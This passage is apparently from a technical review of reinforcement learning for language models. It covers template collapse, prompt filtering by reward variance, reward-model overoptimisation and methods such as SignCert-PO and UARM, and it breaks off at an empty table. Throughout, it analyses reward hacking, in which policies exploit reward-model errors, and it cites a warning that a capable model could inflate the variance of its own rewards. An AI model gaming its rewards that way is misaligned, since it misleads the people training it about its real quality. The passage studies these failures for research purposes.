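When Wang and colleagues trained without a countermeasure, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. In one such Sokoban run, retrieval accuracy was 54% when the success rate peaked. Chance would be 12.5% with their usual eight prompts, so the reasoning still contained a good deal of information about the prompt.

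### How weak rewards might erase differences between prompts

The explanation starts from the bound that Razin and colleagues also used, by which a low reward variance means a small reward gradient. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus do not use the reward, so they do not shrink with its variance. If their combined gradient has size g, their share of the update is at least

g / (g + S × √(reward variance))

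where S is the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π(y | x). With g = 1 and S = 4, that share is at least 20% when the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and at least 71% when it is 0.1.

The entropy bonus could plausibly reduce dependence on the prompt. By the identity above, the change in I(X; Z) equals the change in H(Z) minus the change in H(Z | X). The bonus raises H(Z | X) directly, but H(Z) may not rise as much, in which case I(X; Z) falls. Wang and colleagues also prove that if a fraction α of the reasoning starts to follow a template that ignores the prompt, the mutual information falls to at most 1 − α times its previous value.

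The argument is much weaker for the KL penalty. The reference model's reasoning depends on the prompt, so penalising departures from that model should help preserve this dependence. An appendix to the same paper proves that a policy close enough to the reference model has nearly the same mutual information. The paper also reports that runs with KL or entropy regularisation kept their mutual information stable while the untreated baseline lost it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these terms cause the loss.

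Random drift is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues show that updates with no consistent direction still move the weights away from their starting point, and that the expected squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Since all prompts share the same weights, this drift could blur prompt-specific behaviour even without the regularisers. It may be the better explanation under GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation gives responses with nearly equal rewards advantages of ordinary size.

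### Testing the explanation

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The reward gradient grew with reward variance from each group to the next, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same size. The paper is inconsistent about the prompts with the least variance. According to the text, their reward gradients nearly vanish, but according to a figure caption, substantial gradients remain and carry almost no useful signal. For the KL and entropy terms, the paper also reports only the gradient's size, but whether these terms erase differences between prompts depends on its direction.

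A second experiment ranked Sokoban prompts by how much their rewards varied, then trained a three-billion-parameter model four times, each time on only one quarter of the ranking.

| Prompts used | Spread of rewards | Success rate | Mutual-information measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
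| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

Mutual information worsens steadily from top to bottom, as Wang and colleagues say. They say the same of the success rates, but those form two pairs.

They also call this direct causal evidence, and it does support the claim that reward variance matters. However, solving a Sokoban puzzle earns 10 points, so rewards vary widely only when some attempts succeed and others fail. The lower quarters probably consist mostly of puzzles that the policy always fails, and the policy would learn little from those with or without regularisers. Repeating the lowest-quarter run with the KL and entropy terms switched off would show whether those terms cause the damage.

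The third experiment made the frozen lake more slippery, so that a growing share of moves went in a random direction. Success and mutual information both fell. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, because luck adds variation to the rewards without adding information about which reasoning was better. But a simpler explanation also fits. When moves are mostly random, using the map helps less, so a policy can ignore it and lose little reward.

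### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The proposed remedy is to update only on prompts whose rewards vary. At each step, the code ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it keeps the first three. DAPO's rule of discarding groups whose rewards are all the same is the limiting case in which the code keeps 100% of the variance.

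The table shows the highest success rates reached in training. The last column gives the average change across the frozen lake, maths questions and an arithmetic game.

| Algorithm and model | Sokoban, without → with filter | Average change on three other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.9% → 28.9% | +3.8 points |
| DAPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.2% → 21.3% | +2.2 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% → 21.1% | +0.1 |
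| Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% → 11.7% | +1.1 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3% → 26.2% | −0.3 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0% → 23.2% | +3.4 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% → 47.3% | +3.8 |
| PPO, Llama3.2-3B | 24.4% → 43.2% | +0.8 |

The filter usually helps, but most of the benefit is on Sokoban. In one comparison, it also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer responses were used to compute the gradient.

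The size of the gains is uncertain because the paper reports different scores for what appears to be the same PPO set-up on Sokoban. Without the filter it scores 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% in different parts of the paper, and with the filter 23.6%, 28.9% and 38%. Gains of a point or two could therefore be chance. The filter may also help partly by compensating for a poor choice of batch. The standard batch had 16 attempts at each of eight prompts. Using one attempt at each of 128 prompts, with no filter, reached 23.6%, the same as the filtered standard batch in that comparison. With four attempts at each of 32 prompts, the filter raised success only from 24.2% to 27.4%.

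Dr. GRPO's small gain from filtering out low-variance prompts fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so these prompts have weak reward gradients. Regularisers should therefore dominate on them, and removing them should help a great deal. The result fits better if the filter mainly removes noise, because Dr. GRPO already gives noise on these prompts less weight. But this is only one algorithm, and its runs did unusually badly on the frozen lake for reasons the paper does not explain.

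In another Sokoban comparison, training on the half of the prompts with the most variance gave 44%, and training on the half with the least gave 29%. That order is expected, but training on all the prompts gave only 17%, and the theory doesn't explain why the least informative half should do better than the full set.

The filter fails when all prompts have similar variance, because it then discards data more or less at random. On the frozen lake with GRPO, it lowered success by 3 points in one configuration and 5 in another. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. This ratio was 0.33 in the run that lost 5 points, and 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban runs that improved. It is easy to calculate, but three runs are too few to establish a threshold. Randomness can also remove the filter's advantage, which on the frozen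 lake lasted up to 50% random moves and vanished at 80% and above.

### How well mutual information predicts success

Across runs with different filters and regularisation strengths, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the success rate, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information therefore predicts success better, but it accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the runs' ranks.

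Success rate and retrieval accuracy can diverge widely in individual runs. In one comparison, the most successful filter setting reached a 45% success rate on Sokoban, but its retrieval accuracy was 36%, lower than the unfiltered run's 54%. Choosing prompts by response length gave the highest retrieval accuracy, 91%, but a success rate of only 16%, and the run later collapsed. A sudden fall in mutual information is a good reason to inspect a run, but raising mutual information is a poor goal in itself.

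Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most seven billion parameters, and the main results cover two grid games, an arithmetic game and maths questions. A program calculated every reward. Nobody has yet tested whether training on near-tied scores from a learned reward model causes template collapse in ordinary conversation.

### When rewards are wrong as well as weak

A weak reward has low variance, so the filter can detect it. Reward errors also add variance, which the filter cannot separate from the variance caused by real differences between responses.

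Suppose a batch has four prompts the policy never solves and four it solves half the time. With a perfect verifier, the expected reward variances are 0 and 0.25, and the filter keeps only the four useful prompts. If the verifier flips 10% of its marks, the unsolved prompts have a variance of 0.09, while the others still have 0.25. To reach 90% of the total variance, the filter must then keep seven prompts, including three unsolved ones. With the model judge's error rates on MATH-500, the variances are 0.22 and 0.24, so the ranking would be close to random.

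Systematic errors are worse because the filter may preferentially select the prompts they affect. If a reward model overrates long answers, its scores vary most on prompts whose answers differ most in length, so the filter ranks those prompts highest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on reward variance reliably indicating a useful signal. They also warn that a capable model could learn to inflate the variance of its own rewards.

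Wrong rewards can also hide the problem. They add variance, which enlarges the reward gradient and reduces the regularisers' share of the update. The run then looks healthier by that measure, although the policy learns no more about which reasoning suits which prompt.

### Agents that act without looking at the screen

An earlier study, *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar failure in models that read images. It used PPO to train agents on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The reward depended only on the agent's actions. The agent soon wrote the same thought for different cards, that it should append "10" to the formula. Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters both deteriorated, and doubling the length of training did not help. Unlike in template collapse, the reasoning also lost its variety, so entropy should have revealed the problem.

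Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to rewards that don't measure the quality of the reasoning. Adding a score from a judge model raised the agent's total reward but not its success rate. They solved the problem by having another model correct each thought and training the agent to imitate the corrections alongside PPO. A correction contains far more information than a number, and the agent can still learn from it when all the rewards are equal.

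In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a phone from screenshots. They made "trap" cases by covering part of the screen, altering its contents or changing the instruction, so that the correct action was to go back or stop. An eight-billion-parameter model handled 13.9% of the traps correctly, compared with 60.4% of ordinary steps, and often carried on as if the screen showed the expected content.

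They then trained it in two stages, first on examples of correct behaviour and then with GRPO. During plain GRPO, the share of advantages with an absolute value below 0.01 rose from 14% to 48%. Their alternative estimator adds two made-up rewards, 0 and 1, to every group before calculating the mean and standard deviation, then adjusts how strongly the spread affects the result. Like AVSPO, it gives unanimous groups nonzero advantages, so it would also reinforce a unanimous verdict that was wrong.

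| Training | Traps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 60.4% |
| Examples only | 71.2% | 60.6% |
| Examples, then GRPO | 78.3% | 64.4% |
| Examples, then GRPO with the new estimator | 80.2% | 65.6% |
| Full method without trap cases | 16.8% | 67.1% |

The examples account for most of the improvement, and the new estimator adds only two points. The model also ignored the screen before this training began, so vanishing advantages during GRPO did not cause the habit. The KL penalty probably did not cause it either, because the reference model had already learned from the examples. When Hu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, success on traps still rose sharply, but success on ordinary steps fell from 61.5% to 50.7% in one direction and from 53.3% to 35.1% in the other.

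### Reward models that overlook the prompt

A policy may also learn to ignore the prompt because the reward model ignores it. The standard loss trains the reward model only to score the chosen response above the rejected one. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that each pair of responses typically appears with just one prompt in the training data, so a reward model can reduce its loss by judging the responses alone. Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts in two datasets with unrelated ones and rescored the responses with an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The gaps between chosen and rejected scores stayed centred on their original values. To reduce this effect, they estimate how much of each gap is independent of the prompt and train first on the pairs where that part is small.

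Reward models for mathematics behave somewhat differently. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions. Removing the question lowered average accuracy only from 66.5% to 66.1%, compared with 64.4% without selection. This may be partly because a solution usually repeats the important facts of the problem. Supplying the wrong question did more harm. With a weaker policy and another reward model, choosing among eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the right question and to 32.2% with none, but gave only 24.0% with a wrong one. These models do use the question, but mainly to judge whether the solution is consistent with it.

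Newer reward models also use the prompt to some extent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, compared models' average scores for each prompt with people's average ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, but fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when a fixed generic instruction replaced the prompt. However, this test covers only differences between prompts, which a group baseline subtracts. It doesn't show how much the prompt affects the ranking of responses within a group. To make rewards depend more on the prompt, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a decoder that works back from the response to the prompt. The decoder preferred the original response to a restyled version with the same content in about 80% of cases.

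If a reward model ignored the prompt completely, the best-scoring response would be the same for every prompt. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that training aims for is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model. The prompt x now enters only through π_ref, so here the KL penalty is all that keeps the policy responsive to its input. Suppose the reference model gives a stock response a probability of 1% on every prompt, and the reward model scores it 1 point above everything else. At β = 0.5, the stock response's probability rises to 7%, and at β = 0.2 it rises to 60%. Variance filtering would not prevent this, because each prompt's rewards vary most when the policy gives the stock response about half the time.

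## Reward-model errors that the policy learns to exploit

In the last example, the stock response became more likely because the reward model overrated it on every prompt. A reward model without this bias can also mislead training. Even if its errors average zero over all the policy's responses, training reinforces the high-scoring ones, which tend to have favourable errors as well as high quality.

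### How selecting high scores selects errors

In the additive model, a score s is true quality, with variance v among the responses to a prompt, plus an error e, with variance τ². If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, the expected error in a response with score s is

E[e | s] = τ² / (v + τ²) × (s − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score. The rest of the response's lead, a share of v / (v + τ²), is quality. With equal variances, half of the best response's apparent lead is error. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of eight responses scores about 2.0 points above the average but is only 1.0 point better. The best of 100 leads by about 3.5 points, of which 1.8 are error.

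The straight-line formula depends on normal distributions, but the selection effect occurs without them. If errors are independent of quality, the average of e × (s − s̄) is τ² for any distributions, so responses with positive advantages are overrated on average and those with negative advantages are underrated.

### How repeated updates turn selection into drift

Consider an idealised policy in which every response has its own adjustable probability. Each small update multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηs), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After n updates, the total factor is exp(ts), with t = nη. For normal distributions, the averages over what the policy now writes have changed by

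quality: + t × v

error: + t × τ²

The reward model's errors no longer average zero, because the policy has moved towards responses that the reward model overrates. If the errors and response quality have equal variances, reward rises twice as fast as quality.

This drift happens only if the errors persist, as they do when the reward model is frozen. In a real network, reinforcing one overrated response also makes similar responses more likely, and those responses probably share the error.

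Quality still improves in this model, but by less than the reward increases. More generally, the rate at which average quality changes equals the covariance between quality and score among the policy's current responses. Average quality falls only if that covariance is negative, meaning that higher-scoring responses tend to be worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) likewise note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that normally distributed noise cannot by itself make the true reward fall, yet they observed a fall.

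### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this exploitation by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. Its scores served as the true reward, and it labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

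Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a smaller β allows more training before the decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

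Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. (Length also grew under PPO and GRPO in the dialogue experiment with VRPO.) A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Like early stopping, the KL penalty limited how far the policy went but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

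Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits their win rates. Correcting for length did not prevent the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the best achievable true reward depends on the number of comparisons, M. With a KL budget of K, their theory gives a gain that grows roughly as

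√min(log M, K)

Beyond K ≈ log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a fit on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A fit on log M was hard to tell apart from it, at 99.0%, while a fit on √M explained only 80.3%. More data therefore helps slowly, since √log M grows by only 40% when M grows 500-fold. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. However, they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

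The path that training takes also affects the true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) studied runs that periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. In theory, k such stages should end at the same policy as one stage with a KL penalty k times weaker. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper explains that resets keep the policy in regions where the reward is less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and it proposes penalising that sensitivity directly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the argument linking low sensitivity to accurate rewards needs assumptions, such as continuous actions, that do not hold in the verifier-reward setting it studies.

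### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely to prevent exploitation if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Suppose a policy copies the reference model except in a fraction 10/x of its responses, which all have errors above x. The average error is then about 10 or more. The table compares the policy's KL divergence from the reference model for a heavy tail, where an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and a light tail, where the probability is e⁻ˣ.

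| x | Share of responses changed | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same undeserved reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model by exploiting rarer and larger errors. Nearly all of its responses are unchanged, so its true quality is about the same as the reference model's. With the light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

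The tested reward models looked light-tailed. Scores from a seven-billion-parameter reward model on 16,000 ordinary responses were approximately normal. An adversarial search found higher-scoring text, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about extreme errors, but the favourable theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, which is probably untrue in practice, so it doesn't apply directly. The theorem on heavy tails also shows only that bad policies exist within a small KL divergence, and training may not lead to them.

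Optimising against a reward model can produce heavy-tailed rewards even when the rewards for ordinary responses don't show heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found heavier-than-normal tails in token-level attacks on a reward model under a KL penalty, and the gold reward rose and then declined. Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL does, kept the gold reward steadier. Bounding the reward also rules out arbitrarily large errors. Group normalisation limits the size of each update, but an overrated response still gets a positive advantage whenever the policy samples it.

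A policy can still exploit a bounded reward. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a KL limit keeps exploitation rare only if the limit is tight and exploitation was already rare in the reference model. If the reference model exploits a flaw once in 1,000 responses, a divergence of 0.5 nats allows the policy to exploit it in up to 13% of responses, and 6.9 nats allows it to do so in all of them.

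### Advantage sign robustness

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SignCert-PO. The method calculates the smallest change in the reward model that would flip the sign of each response's advantage, and gives less weight to responses whose signs flip easily.

A typical reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, called features, and its last layer computes the score as w · h + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. With only the mean subtracted, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantage of response j is

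Aⱼ = w · (hⱼ − h̄)

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. Changing w by a vector of length ε changes this advantage by at most ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign, which Ono and colleagues call the certified radius, is therefore

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage by its worst case over all changes of length up to ε:

Ãⱼ = (1 − ε/Δⱼ) × Aⱼ

Here are three made-up responses with ε = 0.1.

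| Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius Δ | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.80 |
| +0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| +1.0 | 12 | 0.08 | −0.2 | −0.20 |

An advantage's sign is fragile if the advantage is small or if the response's features are far from the group's average. The method gives a response a negative weight whenever Δ is below ε, which reverses the direction of its update, so "down-weighting" understates the effect. The code sets ε in each batch so that a chosen share of the responses falls below it. In the main experiment, the best share was 40%. Clipping the weights at zero would test whether the reversal helps or whether ignoring those responses would be enough.

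### How well SignCert-PO works

Ono and colleagues used the gold-model design. They used a gold reward model to label pairs of responses from the starting policy, trained a proxy the same size as the policy on those labels, and then evaluated the trained policy with the gold model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the reference answer.

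| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
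| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble averages the scores of three reward models and subtracts a penalty for their disagreement. BSPO restricts the policy to responses that its starting behaviour supports. AdvPO penalises uncertain scores, estimating the uncertainty from the reward model's training data.

SignCert-PO came first in five of six settings, but by a large margin in only two; in the other three, its lead was within about one standard deviation. It gained most with the smallest model, Pythia 1B, whose reward model lost accuracy fastest as the policy changed. SignCert-PO also led in that setting when Gemma-3-27B, a model from an unrelated family, judged the summaries, with a win rate of 43.7% against 13.3% for Dr. GRPO.

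Most of that gain comes from avoiding a late decline. Dr. GRPO reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. SignCert-PO would beat Dr. GRPO stopped at its peak by about four to six points. Like VRPO, it is most useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop training. Dr. GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats, far above the natural logarithm of the proxy's 116,000 training comparisons, which is about 12. The budget of Aouad and colleagues therefore does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

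Several checks support the idea that fragile signs are often wrong. Signs matched the gold model's more often for responses with a larger radius. The radius also predicted which signs survived random changes to the whole reward model, with a rank correlation of 0.72, although the formula covers only the last layer. During training, the proxy ranked pairs of the policy's own responses correctly 62.8% of the time under SignCert-PO and 52.9% under Dr. GRPO. Since the proxies were the same, that difference reflects the responses each policy learned to produce.

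Much of the benefit remains without the features. A version that used only the size of the advantage scored 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method. The full method adds almost no time to each training step, so there is little reason to prefer the simpler version.

The choice of threshold matters more. With Pythia 1B, the win rate was 20.3% when 10% of responses fell below ε, 42.8% at 25%, 60.0% at 40% and 53.4% at 50%. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do. SignCert-PO also needs a KL penalty. With a very weak penalty, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.

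Repeating the Pythia 1B experiment with 5, 10 and 20 times as many preference comparisons gave mixed results. With 10 times as many, SignCert-PO scored 77.9% at its best threshold, against 55.3% for Dr. GRPO. With 20 times as many, SignCert-PO scored no more than 56.1% at any threshold, against 64.1% for Dr. GRPO. These were single runs, and the reward model was probably overfitting at 20 times the data, but the last result counts against the paper's statement that the method does no harm when the reward model is reliable.

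### Uncertainty-aware advantage reweighting

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UARM, a reward model that estimates the error in each score separately. UARM predicts quantiles of the rating that a response might receive and uses the median as the score. The quantiles divide the range of ratings into equally likely bins, which are wider where the model is less confident.

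A fifth of the training data, held out, then calibrates the intervals. For each held-out response, the method counts how many adjacent bins it needs to cover the actual rating, always using the narrowest run of bins. It then picks the number that covers 90% of these responses. For a new response, the narrowest run of that many bins is the prediction interval. If its width is φᵢ, Pan and colleagues estimate the error variance as

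τᵢ² = (φᵢ / 1.645)²

They subtract the group's average error variance from the variance of its scores to estimate the variance of true quality, v. If the result is negative, they set v to a tiny positive number. The new advantage is

Ãᵢ = v / (v + τᵢ²) × (rᵢ − r̄) / √v

where rᵢ is the score and r̄ the group's mean. The first factor is the share of a response's lead that the selection formula attributes to quality, so the method in effect removes the expected error from each score. If the intervals are accurate, this is a principled correction. When all errors in a group have the same variance, it also shrinks noisy groups relative to clean ones, which GRPO does not do.

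Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good, short answer scores 8, and a long, heavily formatted one scores 20. The mean of the four scores is 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. To show what the correction does, we can assume that the other two responses score 5 and 3, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 10 for the score of 20 and 1 for the rest.

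| Score | Assumed error | GRPO | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.91 | −1.35 |
| 20 | 10 | +1.67 | +0.39 |

The overrated response now has much less influence, but training discourages the good answer slightly more than before. The method multiplies each advantage by a positive number, so it cannot correct a wrong sign. The sign is wrong because the mean still gives the doubtful score full weight. Weighting each score by its reliability would lower the mean from 9 to about 6 and give the good answer a positive advantage.

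The formula for the error variance also appears to contain a mistake. For a normal distribution, 1.645 standard deviations is half the width of a 90% interval. Dividing the full width by 1.645 therefore doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. In the example, the average error variance would then exceed the variance of the scores, so v and all four advantages would be almost zero. This is safer than reinforcing the bad answer, but the policy would also learn almost nothing from the reliable scores.

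The UARM experiments tested only the reward model. On three datasets of rated responses, each method predicted the ratings and selected the half of the responses for which its predictions were most certain. UARM's predictions explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variance in the ratings of its selected half, compared with 39.5%, 63.2% and 88.1% for an ensemble of separately trained networks. Because each method selected its own half, the scores reflect both how well it predicts ratings and how well it identifies doubtful predictions. The abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper leaves policy training to future work.

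### Reward-model ensembles

Ensembles estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several reward models. This works only for errors that the models do not share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance 1 and an individual part that also has variance 1. Averaging m models leaves an error variance of

1 + 1/m

If true quality also has variance 1, error makes up 67% of the best response's lead with one model, 57% with three and 52% with ten. Adding more models never brings this below 50%, and the models' disagreement doesn't measure the error they share.

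Two earlier papers, both from 2024 and summarised by Ono and colleagues, are consistent with this. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking in the gold-model design. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploited misleading features when all the models in an ensemble agreed on them.

In Ono and colleagues' own tests, the ensemble did better than Dr. GRPO on instructions but worse on summaries. With Pythia 1B, it ended below the untrained policy, and one of its summaries was mostly the word "help". Using three full-sized reward models instead of smaller ones did not improve the result. SignCert-PO did better than the ensemble in all six settings and needed only one reward model. No such comparison exists for UARM, which has beaten ensembles only at predicting ratings.

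Banerjee and colleagues used their ten reward models to make the KL penalty stronger for responses on which the models disagree. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with the ordinary one, then scored them all with a larger reward model. The share that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%, while the average reward hardly changed (0.34 against 0.31). Six further comparisons also showed lower risk, but in those the researchers drew the noisy rewards at random around the value they treated as true, so the errors averaged zero by design.

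### When the reward model is confidently wrong

Suppose annotators usually preferred answers with headings and bullet points, and the reward model learned to reward formatting even where it makes an answer worse. The reward model would then make large, consistent errors with high confidence.

SignCert-PO would probably miss them. Since Aⱼ = w · (hⱼ − h̄), its radius can also be written as

Δⱼ = ‖w‖ × |cos θⱼ|

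where θⱼ is the angle between w and the response's difference from the group's average features. The radius is largest when a response differs from the others in exactly the way that the reward model rewards most. If the reward model has learned to reward formatting strongly, a heavily formatted answer has a robust sign, whether or not it is good. Ono and colleagues' small demonstration avoided this case. Its exploitative responses relied on features to which the reward model gave a weight of 0.4, against 1.0 for the legitimate ones, and that made their signs fragile.

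UARM would give the formatted answer a narrow interval if formatted answers in its calibration data had consistently high ratings. If those ratings are mistaken, the interval reliably covers the wrong value. The 90% coverage holds only for responses drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training moves the policy away from that distribution. Intervals for the policy's new responses may then be narrow and wrong.

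An ensemble trained on the same comparisons would learn the same preference for formatting, so its members would agree. Banerjee and colleagues' penalty restrains the policy less when members agree, so the policy can move towards formatted answers faster than towards other answers with equally high scores.

All of these methods can make confident errors more influential, because shrinking the uncertain advantages leaves the confident ones with a larger share of the update. Corrections based on flip rates, covered two sections ahead, need outside information about how often the reward is wrong.

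Fresh judgements of the policy's own responses can reveal a confident error, provided that the people giving them do not share it. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced points in a run. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

βd log k

The gain comes entirely from the β term, which they associate with unfamiliar responses. Retraining the reward model, however often, does not remove the ordinary selection effect, which they associate with α. Ono and colleagues tested retraining with a method that reweights the comparisons to suit the current policy. It raised Dr. GRPO's win rate with Pythia 1B from 21.0% to 57.6%, and combining it with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%, in one run each.

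## How much reward noise training survives

Experiments have given conflicting results on how many wrong rewards training can withstand. In one, a model learned nearly as much with 30% of its rewards reversed as with none. In another, reversing 20% of the rewards stopped any visible learning for 100 steps. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

### Whether noise changes the speed or the outcome

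Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends. They use the flip model, in which errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt and σ̃ the standard deviation of its observed rewards. Under GRPO, the expected advantages of right and wrong responses differ by J/σ̃, where J is Youden's index. For a simplified policy that chooses between one right and one wrong response, the success rate then changes at the rate

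dp/dt = η × (J / σ̃) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive. If J is above zero, the success rate rises towards 100%, provided that it did not start at exactly zero. If J is below zero, it falls towards zero. At J = 0 the average update is zero and the policy only drifts. Noise with a positive J therefore changes how long learning takes and leaves the end point alone.

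Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. The slowdown is greater late in training. With a perfect verifier, the policy's error rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the verifier rejects any right answers, the error rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Reaching a 1% error rate then takes about ten times as long as reaching 10%, compared with about three times as long with a perfect verifier.

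To test the theory, they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. They flipped each verdict independently at fixed rates and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
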